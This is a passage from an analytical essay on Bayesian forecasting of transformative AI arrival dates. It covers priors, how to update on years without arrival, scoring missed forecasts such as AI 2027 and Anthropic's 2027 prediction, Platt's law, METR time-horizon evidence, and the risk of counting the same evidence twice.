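In a mixture, non-arrival also changes the weights. Suppose someone gives 40% weight to the view that current methods will produce transformative AI within ten years, with each year equally likely. They give the other 60% to a constant chance of 1% a year. After five years without arrival, the early view has lost half its probability and the other view about 5%:

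early view: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.200

constant chance: 0.6 × 0.951 = 0.571

Dividing each by their sum, 0.771, gives weights of 26% and 74%. The chance for next year is 20% under the early view, which has five equally likely years left, and 1% under the other view. The overall probability for next year is therefore 0.26 × 20% + 0.74 × 1%, or 5.9%.

| Years without arrival | Weight on the early view | Probability for the next year | Near-term probability |
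|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 4.6% | 46% |
| 5 | 26% | 5.9% | 33% |
| 9 | 7% | 7.7% | 16% |
| 10 | 0% | 1.0% | 10% |

The forecaster steadily loses confidence in the early view, yet their probability for the next year keeps rising until the tenth year, then drops to 1%. It follows from the arithmetic that their figure for the coming year is higher than ever before after nine years without transformative AI, though it may look as if they ignored those years.

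The drop is sudden because the early view has a fixed end. If that view instead assigned a constant 10% chance to each year, it would still have 20% of the weight after ten years, and the forecaster's annual chance would decline gradually, as it does under a Pareto-type prior. The advantage of a fixed end is that everyone can see when the view has failed, provided its holder doesn't postpone the end as it approaches.

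### How much the failures since 1956 count

Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is only weak evidence that AGI is unlikely by 2036. The table illustrates this by comparing the chance of success within the next sixteen years, calculated at the start of research, with the same chance calculated after 64 failures. Both calculations use his formula with one virtual success.

| First-trial probability | Chance, at the start, of 64 failures in a row | AGI within 16 years, judged at the start | AGI within 16 years, judged at the end of 2020 |
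|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 1.5% | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 43% | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 94% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Someone who began with Laplace's rule should be very surprised by 64 years without transformative AI, and their forecast falls by nearly four fifths. Someone who began with a 1/300 chance for the first year would have thought such a run 82% likely, so their forecast falls by only a sixth. The median wait grows by 64 years in both cases, from 1 year to 65 for the first person and from 299 to 363 for the second.

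Davidson concludes that anyone who assigns a probability much below 5% for 2036 must be relying mainly on a low starting chance, unless they use evidence that his report leaves out.

Changing the number of virtual successes can reverse this conclusion. The next table takes three of Davidson's estimates that assume a first-trial probability of 1/100 and adds the initial probability of a hundred failures in a row.

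| Virtual successes | Chance of 100 failures in a row | Annual chance after 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78% | 1/1,100 |
| 1 | 50% | 1/200 |
| 10 | 38% | 1/110 |

A hundred failures are the least surprising in the first row, yet they lower the estimate the most there. With so few virtual successes, the initial 1/100 averages over a small chance that AGI is easy and a large chance that it is extremely hard. The failures were likely because, under this prior, AGI is probably extremely hard. But they also make it much less likely that AGI is easy, and that possibility accounted for nearly all of the 1/100.

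A sceptic who wants past failures to count for more can therefore use 0.1 virtual successes. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, this lowers the forecast for 2036 from 8.9% to 2.0%. Davidson replies that such a large update would be reasonable only if we had known at the start that AGI was either very easy or very hard, and we can't know that from the evidence he allows. Someone might defend that belief by arguing that intelligence either depends on a simple trick or requires many separate inventions, but they would then be relying on a theory of intelligence as well as on the failures.

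### Scoring a date that has passed

When a date passes without transformative AI, our confidence in a forecaster should fall by an amount that depends on the probability they gave to arrival by then. Suppose we trust a forecaster and a sceptic equally, and the forecaster gave a 27% chance of arrival by the date while the sceptic gave 2%. The forecaster then gave a 73% chance of non-arrival, and the sceptic gave 98%. The Bayes factor in favour of the sceptic is 98/73, or about 1.3, and our trust in the forecaster falls from 50% to 73/(73 + 98), or about 43%.

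| Probability the forecaster gave | Bayes factor for the sceptic after a miss | Trust in the forecaster after a miss | Trust in the forecaster if AI had arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 48% | 83% |
| 27% | 1.3 | 43% | 93% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 34% | 96% |
| 80% | 4.9 | 17% | 98% |

If transformative AI doesn't arrive by a given date, that hardly counts against a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance, but it is a serious failure for one who gave it 80%. A sceptic also deserves little credit for being right about a date that the forecaster thought unlikely too. Several misses add up only if they concern separate periods. Four misses in a row at 27% each give a Bayes factor of about 3.2, but four forecasts that all gave 27% to the same period count as one miss.

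Kokotajlo gives 27% to the arrival by 2028 of AI that matches top human experts, so if 2029 begins without it, we should trust him slightly less. Many people will probably lose much more trust in him than that, because the scenario he co-wrote is called *AI 2027*. That year was only a likely one in a wide distribution, and Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario was published, though newspapers have reported that its authors were confident of 2027. Scoring the authors' revised dates also requires knowing which event each one refers to, and the forecasting group FutureSearch, which also contributed to the project, warns that this isn't always clear.

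Anthropic made a bolder forecast. In March 2025 it told the American government that it expected "powerful AI", at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make this testable. It would count the forecast as clearly wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously couldn't do any of three things:

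- run AI research with practically no human help
- do nearly all the remote work of a typical research company or laboratory
- automate the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

Anthropic gave no probability, so the post infers one from Anthropic's wording. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, while "could" sounds more like 25%. The post settles on about 50%, compared with its own forecast of 6%. A reader who initially trusted the two forecasts equally would give Anthropic's 35% of their trust after a miss and 89% after a success. If Anthropic meant 25%, its share would fall only to 44% after a miss. A forecaster who uses vague words can therefore claim most of the credit for a success and avoid most of the blame for a failure. The post concludes that a single miss at 50% shouldn't change anyone's mind very much, but that those who made the forecast should admit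 the miss and update.

The post also asks for interim predictions, which people can check before the main date. Anthropic's head, Amodei, for example, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code some time between June and September 2025. That autumn, Redwood Research judged that this had probably not come true. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's own merged code in May 2026, so the predicted date seems too early, but not wildly wrong. A yes-or-no score at the deadline doesn't distinguish an event that comes a year late from one that never comes, although the two have very different implications for the forecaster's next date. Redwood Research also doubts that the share of code is a good measure, since Anthropic's employees reported working only 20% to 40% faster when AI was already writing much of their code.

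Older forecasts need checking against the original text. In the comments on his dialogue about biological estimates, Yudkowsky calls a 1988 argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec wrong and suggests that Moravec revised it after ten years had made it look less likely. Other commenters went back to Moravec's book, where he had written that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough computing power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. Those dates were for hardware, but Paul Christiano read Moravec as expecting the main effects of AI between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Another reader found a passage that implies human equivalence by 2028. On either reading, the date has not passed yet.

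### "About thirty years away"

People who distrust AI forecasts often point out that the technology always seems to be about thirty years away, an observation known as Platt's law. The blog post *How's that Singularity coming along?* quotes its origin, a 1993 article by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, but acknowledged Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty. Yudkowsky applied the law to Cotra's 2020 report, whose median forecast was also about thirty years away.

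The best-known test of such claims uses public predictions from a collection that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute commissioned. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, reduced 95 of these predictions to a single date each. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. They also tested the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

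They also found that 15 predictions that had already failed had much the same distribution of waiting times as the whole collection, and inferred that recent predictions probably suffer from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows that this inference is mistaken, because predictions with short waiting times fail first. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, half of the failed predictions would be ten-year ones, although these were only a third of all predictions. So if the failed predictions have the same distribution of waiting times as the whole collection, the recent predictions must differ from the old ones.

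AI Impacts then compared old and new predictions directly in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, using the 65 left after it removed duplicates, survey results and entries that weren't about general AI. The median prediction was 30 years away, as Platt's law implies. Predictions from before and after 2000 had similar distributions, and the correlation between when a prediction was made and how many years away it put AI was only 0.13. But all six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than 30 years, which would happen only 1.6% of the time if each had an even chance of being shorter.

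Past AI predictions provide less evidence than they seem to. Most were made within about twenty years of one another, so they can't show much about a longer trend. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016, found that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. People who make public predictions also tend to give dates earlier than similar people who answer surveys, by roughly a decade according to AI Impacts.

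The one early survey doesn't fit the story of constant optimism. In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie published the answers of 63 computer scientists, and almost all expected human-level systems to take more than twenty years. The median answer was fifty years, though the survey offered no option between twenty and fifty. MIRI pointed out before 2023 that those who answered "more than 50 years" would be right if human-level AI had not arrived by then, but that this would show little skill, because the answer covers both several decades and several thousand years.

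Forecasters could keep predicting that transformative AI is thirty years away without ignoring the evidence. AI Impacts notes that some reasonable priors look the same after time has passed. For example, someone with an exponential prior with a median of thirty years should keep giving a median of thirty more years for as long as transformative AI hasn't arrived. Muehlhauser thought that the median forecast had moved later by about one year per calendar year, as this prior implies. Under this prior, there was a 25% chance that transformative AI wouldn't arrive in the sixty years from 1963 to 2023, so decades of failed predictions are only moderate evidence against the prior, however many people made them.

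The more serious problem is that nobody in 1963 could have known the annual chance so exactly. Someone who was unsure of it, and held a Pareto-type prior with a = 1 and b = 30, would have had a median of ninety more years by 2023. To keep the median at thirty, they would have needed steady encouraging news that cancelled the effect of the years without transformative AI. This is possible, since computers became vastly more powerful over those decades, but it would be quite a coincidence.

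Muehlhauser's simpler explanation is that people who have no idea how to build a technology choose a date between ten and fifty years away. An earlier date seems too soon to them, and a later one seems overconfident unless they can name a specific obstacle. They may also adopt a view because others hold it, which is called an information cascade. *Timelines to Transformative AI* found most of the recent medians between 10 and 40 years away, and advised some caution about this agreement because of Platt's law and information cascades.

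If these explanations are right, a thirty-year forecast tells us little about when AI will arrive, because people who habitually choose thirty years would do so whether AI was five years away or two hundred. We should therefore discount the forecast and return to our prior, as with any model we doubt, rather than move to a later date.

Forecasters have also stopped following the law. It would put today's median in the mid-2050s, but Scott Alexander, in a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, describes a debate that ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mainly from people who expect current methods to fail. Kokotajlo's median was about fifty years away in 2018 and is now about four years away. He and others have shortened their forecasts by much more than the number of years that have passed, which they could not have done by updating only on non-arrival.

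## Updating on evidence of progress

Forecasters who have moved to earlier dates were responding mostly to evidence about what AI systems can do. How far such evidence should move someone depends on its Bayes factor, and the calculation is simplest with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% near-term probability means odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule then takes one multiplication:

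odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

For example, someone who thinks transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years has odds of 1 to 9. If they then see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will arrive in that time as if it won't, their odds rise to 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%.

| Near-term probability before | After a Bayes factor of 10 | After a Bayes factor of 100 |
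|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 30% | 81% | 98% |

People who agree completely about the evidence can end up further apart than they began. If two forecasters start at 1% and 30%, 29 percentage points apart, evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 moves them to 9% and 81%, 72 points apart. They would need much stronger evidence to converge. Even a factor of 100, which MacAskill said people regard as decisive, leaves someone who began at 0.1% thinking that near arrival is unlikely.

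### Priors that evidence can barely move

A prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because multiplying odds of zero by any Bayes factor gives zero. A probability of 100% can't change either. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised giving some probability to everything that isn't logically impossible. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. A prior over compute that begins at 10^30 operations breaks the rule, because it gives zero probability to transformative AI arriving in the next four years. If AI took over most research next year, someone with this prior would still have to deny, by Bayes' rule, that transformative AI had arrived.

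Thin-tailed priors obey the rule but can come close to breaking it. Suppose two forecasters both have a median wait of thirty years. One uses a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five years, and the other uses a log-normal distribution with a sigma of 1. The first forecaster's probability of arrival within ten years is 0.003%, and the second's is 14%. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 raises these figures to 0.3% and 94%. The first forecaster would need a factor of about 32,000 to reach an even chance, although they probably chose the normal distribution because it was familiar, not because they were so sure that transformative AI wouldn't arrive within ten years.

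Suppose both forecasters then see evidence pointing to a wait of about ten years, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is five years. The first forecaster's posterior is centred on twenty years, halfway between the prior and the evidence, and still gives the next ten years only a 0.2% probability. The second forecaster's probability for the same period rises to 44%. When a thin-tailed prior and the evidence differ greatly, one of them is probably wrong, but the first forecaster's calculation averages them as if both were sound.

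### A Bayes factor for longer tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes people. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR once estimated that the longest horizon was doubling every seven months. Growth has since sped up, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file, lists time horizons of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later.

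One can estimate a Bayes factor by asking how probable it was, as of the start of 2025, that horizons would keep doubling every four to five months into 2026. The answer may depend on whether transformative AI is near, moderately distant or far away.

A sceptic would say that the growth was about as likely whether transformative AI is near or far. Companies train their models heavily on tasks that a computer can check, and the horizon is measured on such tasks. AI has also mastered many other tests, including chess, without transforming the world. An optimist would say that if transformative AI is more than thirty years away, some serious obstacle must lie ahead. Longer tasks are a natural place for one to appear, since they require planning and recovery from mistakes, but none has appeared there.

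The table puts invented numbers on both views, starting from the worked distribution used earlier.

| Arrival | Prior | Sceptic: chance of this growth | Sceptic's posterior | Optimist: chance of this growth | Optimist's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 20% | 55% | 24% | 70% | 53% |
| 10 to 30 years | 30% | 50% | 33% | 30% | 34% |
| Later or never | 50% | 40% | 43% | 7% | 13% |

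The Bayes factor for near arrival compares the top row with the other two rows combined. For the optimist, the chance of this growth if arrival is more than ten years away is (30 × 30% + 50 × 7%) / 80, or 16%, so the Bayes factor is 70/16, or about 4.5. The sceptic's is about 1.3. Both are well below 10. The optimist finds the growth ten times as probable with near arrival as with distant arrival, but the middle row lowers the Bayes factor because fast growth now could also occur if transformative AI is twenty years away.

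The Bayes factor therefore depends partly on the prior. Someone with a uniform prior over a thousand years has almost all their probability in the bottom row, so the optimist's numbers give them a factor of 9.4. This raises their near-term probability only from 1% to 8.7%.

The growth surprised people. In January 2026, a researcher who now works at METR published forecasts for software engineering that year. A month later, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, the same researcher judged them much too conservative. But a surprise isn't necessarily evidence that transformative AI will arrive soon. If everyone had given the growth a 10% chance whatever arrival date they assumed, the Bayes factor would be 1.

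Recent AI progress would be more informative if people who expected transformative AI soon had predicted it better than those who didn't. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found roughly this pattern. Superforecasters, who have the best records in geopolitical forecasting, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. This is a reason to trust the leaders more about the next year of capabilities, but a weaker reason to trust their dates for transformative AI, which depend on obstacles that may not have come up in the last 18 months.

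### Measurement limits and real work

METR's 12-hour time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The upper end is so high because the test has few long tasks. When METR first estimated a horizon for Opus 4.5, it got an upper limit of over 20 hours and said it didn't think this reflected the model's actual abilities. The discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* points out that the model completed about half of the tasks lasting 4 to 16 hours but only a quarter of those lasting 2 to 4 hours. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a smooth curve to uneven results like these.

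The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its set of tasks and its testing software, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the AI systems were the same. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR notes that the new doubling time is within the old one's margin of error.

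Progress looks less dramatic when measured at a higher standard of reliability. Opus 4.6 completes 12-hour tasks half the time, but it succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 70 minutes. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the length of task completed half the time grew 2.4-fold, while the length completed 80% of the time grew only 1.4-fold.

Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans may not be equally hard for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth was therefore easier than it looked. This objection applies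 less to growth from 5 hours to 12, because difficulty rises roughly as METR assumed outside the 2-to-30-minute range.

The larger worry is that the tasks differ from most work. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

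In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend suggests, and that the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly than forecast. He argues that the gap exists because a benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which excludes much of the mess of real work. He uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less.

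A forecaster can include such doubts in the Bayes factor. Suppose the optimist accepts a 30% chance that the chart is uninformative about how far away transformative AI is, in which case the growth had a 50% chance regardless of when transformative AI arrives. The probability of the growth under distant arrival rises from 7% to 0.7 × 7% + 0.3 × 50%, or 20%. Adjusting every row this way cuts the Bayes factor from 4.5 to 2.5 and the near-term posterior from 53% to 38%. With this much doubt about the measure, the Bayes factor can't exceed 0.85/0.15, or 5.7, however striking the growth.

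Evidence from inside a company could avoid some of these problems. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though this estimate was very uncertain, and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. If AI speeds up its own development, transformative AI is more likely to arrive soon, because progress no longer depends only on hiring people and buying chips.

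But this estimate also relies on tasks that are easy to check, and METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

### Counting the same progress twice

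A prior over compute already assumes that compute will grow. Someone who gets a 25% near-term probability from such a prior and then raises it because companies are building data centres has counted the same growth twice. If compute grows faster than they assumed, they should put the new rate into the prior and recalculate the dates.

Longer time horizons overlap with the compute prior too, because extra compute is one reason models can now do longer tasks. The factor used to update on them should therefore compare how probable the longer horizons were under near and distant arrival, given the growth in compute. The optimist's factor of 4.5 would raise the 25% to 60%. If accounting for compute makes the longer horizons less surprising under distant arrival, and so reduces the factor to 2, the result is 40%.

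Expert forecasts already reflect even more of the evidence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gives four reasons for moving to earlier dates. Three concern METR's time horizons: the new version of the test, results for new models and a shorter estimated doubling time. The fourth is that Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo. Anyone who adopts the forecasters' median and then updates on METR's chart counts the same evidence twice.

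The date when a survey's answers were collected shows roughly which evidence they can reflect. AI Impacts published its latest survey of AI researchers in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so a forecaster who starts from them can update on everything that happened in 2025 and 2026. A forecaster who starts from a survey taken in May 2026 should update only on later news, such as METR's report on Anthropic.

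Agreement between forecasts can also mislead. Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears independently in surveys, prediction sites and compute models. But the people behind these different methods have all seen the same AI systems, so the moves may have a single cause.

The same applies to a run of results on one chart. After one new model keeps to the trend, even a forecaster who expects distant arrival should expect the trend to continue for a while, so later models that keep to it are weaker evidence of near arrival. Suppose the first model has a Bayes factor of 2, and each later model has a 90% chance of keeping to the trend if arrival is near and an 80% chance if it is distant. If five models in a row keep to it, the total factor is 2 × (90/80)⁴, or about 3.2, rather than the 32 that comes from counting a factor of 2 for each.

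Davidson suspects a similar error in his own prior. Replying to a reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, he says that knowing AGI hadn't arrived may have influenced his range for the first-trial probability, which would make the range too cautious.

### How published forecasts moved from 2020 to 2026

Forecasts of transformative AI were not moving earlier in the years before 2020. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed AI researchers in late 2019 and got a median of 2060 for machines that collectively do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A similar 2016 survey had given 2058 when they analysed it the same way. They also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and among the 49 they could match, the median had moved from 2062 to 2076. A shift of 14 years in little more than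 three is much more than non-arrival alone would normally justify, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Meanwhile, researchers had brought forward their dates for several nearer milestones. In 2016 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2059, and in 2019 by 2034.

After 2022 the long-range forecasts moved earlier as well. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the AI Impacts surveys, in which researchers estimate when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate moved 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. Only 10% of the researchers invited to the latest survey replied, and those at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because these companies now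 publish less. Respondents may also have assumed smoother progress than we will get, since the 2016 version of the question was conditional on nothing seriously disrupting scientific activity.

| Forecasters | Event | Earlier median | Later medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2059 (2022) | 2047 (2023), 2042 (December 2024) |
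| AI Impacts surveys | Machines could do every occupation | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023), 2098 (December 2024) |
| Metaculus | AGI, by the site's own criteria | About 50 years away (2020) | About 5 years away (2025) |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, at up to five times the human cost | | 2050 (April to May 2026) |
| Kokotajlo | AI companies would rather lay off all their human software engineers than stop using AI for that work | Late 2029 (start of 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |

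The Metaculus figures come from a graph that Ord discusses in Forethought's essay. He also cites Helen Toner's observation that people with "long" timelines used to see no sign of AGI arriving within thirty years, whereas many now expect human-level AI in ten or twenty.

*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares the Forecasting Research Institute panel's detailed definition of AGI with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. The report's prediction will therefore be hard to score.

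Kokotajlo moved his forecast later after 2023, then earlier again in 2026. He used to think AI would need an 80% time horizon of about three years of work to replace a company's software engineers, and now thinks it will need about one. This change removes only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimated rate of one doubling every four months. Going from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 10.7 doublings. At that rate AI would get there in late 2029, so a median of mid-2028 seems to require the doubling time to average less than three months.

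By contrast, *METR Time Horizons* expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, takes up a sizeable share of compute. Written after METR's January update, it nonetheless puts the trend at tenfold growth a year and says this suggests a median of three years to AGI.

METR's report on Anthropic prompted another round of forecasts with earlier dates in November 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that the researcher Paul Christiano now considers an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will exist in 2027 at somewhat below even, and he presents this as lower than what the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, expects. He adds that governments or companies could delay these dates by slowing development. His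 forecast doesn't directly contradict the institute's date of 2050, because AI could automate AI research before it beats top experts at most other work.

### Different priors or different readings of the evidence

People disagree only partly because they are forecasting different events. The rest of the disagreement comes from their priors or from how they read the evidence. The next table applies the sceptic's and the optimist's readings of METR's chart to three priors.

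| Prior near-term probability | After the sceptic's reading | After the optimist's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (uniform over 1,000 years) | 1.4% | 8.7% |
| 2.6% (Davidson's calendar years) | 3.5% | 19% |
| 20% (the worked distribution) | 24% | 53% |

A sceptic with the thousand-year prior ends at 1.4%, and an optimist with the worked distribution at 53%. Adopting only the optimist's reading of the evidence would move the sceptic to 8.7%, and adopting only the optimist's prior would move them to 24%. In this example the prior matters more, but the table includes just one piece of evidence. If people disagreed as much about two more separate pieces, their readings could easily matter more than their priors.

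Real disputes show signs of both different priors and different readings of the evidence. Naam and Kokotajlo look at the same chart but disagree about whether longer tasks on a benchmark tell us much about real research. Changing their priors wouldn't settle that, but more data from inside the companies might. Superforecasters usually start from base rates, so their slow forecasts may come from low priors. But they may also know less about AI, so their record doesn't settle the question.

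People also differ in whom they trust. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself), Mowshowitz barely changed his view after METR's report because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same about themselves. He thinks people who made large updates were wrong to have discounted those statements. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. For someone who already believed the companies, the report's Bayes factor was close to 1. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had an interest in seeming to progress fast, so it was reasonable to wait for an outside check and then update on it.

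Forecasters could separate the two sources of disagreement by stating their probabilities before the results come in. Each would say how long a task they expect AI to be able to complete one year from now if transformative AI is near, and how long if it is distant. If their answers match but their forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive differ, the difference must come from their priors or from older evidence. Published medians don't include these conditional predictions.

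### Which way Davidson's omitted evidence points now

In 2021 Davidson thought his near-term probabilities were too high because AI was still far from AGI. He said it was nowhere near being able to be a good parent, run a company, write a novel or conduct scientific research, for example. The size of the adjustment, he said, depends on how far AI is from AGI, how fast it is progressing, how steady that pace will be and how sure one is about all three. He told a reader that ruling out AGI until the end of 2028 would lower the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to about 4%.

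Most of the other evidence he had left out supported a higher probability. Expert surveys and Cotra's report both gave higher probabilities than his. Economic history was ambiguous, because output per person in the United States has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, while models fitted to the much longer history of world output often predict a large acceleration this century.

The answers to his four questions now give less reason than they did in 2021 to lower the near-term figures or to rule out transformative AI in the next five years. AI has come closer to conducting research, and progress is faster than it was then and has stayed that fast for several years. Confidence in these answers is still low because the tests measure judgement poorly.

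The failures of judgement are still evidence against AGI arriving very soon. Suppose METR had a 40% chance of finding that AI designed no useful evaluations if AGI is less than two years away, and a 90% chance otherwise. The Bayes factor is 0.44, which lowers the probability of AGI within two years from 5% to 2.3%. The same finding is much weaker evidence against AGI within ten years, since AI has time to improve. If the chance of the finding was 80% with AGI less than ten years away and 90% otherwise, a 20% probability of AGI within ten years falls only to 18%.

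Davidson's calendar-year prior is a good starting point for this update because it uses no evidence about AI's abilities or the growth of its inputs, so nothing in METR's chart is counted twice. The optimist's reading of the chart raises the near-term probability of AGI from 2.6% to 19%, and the sceptic's raises it to 3.5%. When the sceptic also takes the failures of judgement into account, the probability falls to 3.1%, which is still above the prior. To end below 2.6%, the sceptic would need other evidence that was clearly less probable if AGI is near than if it is not.
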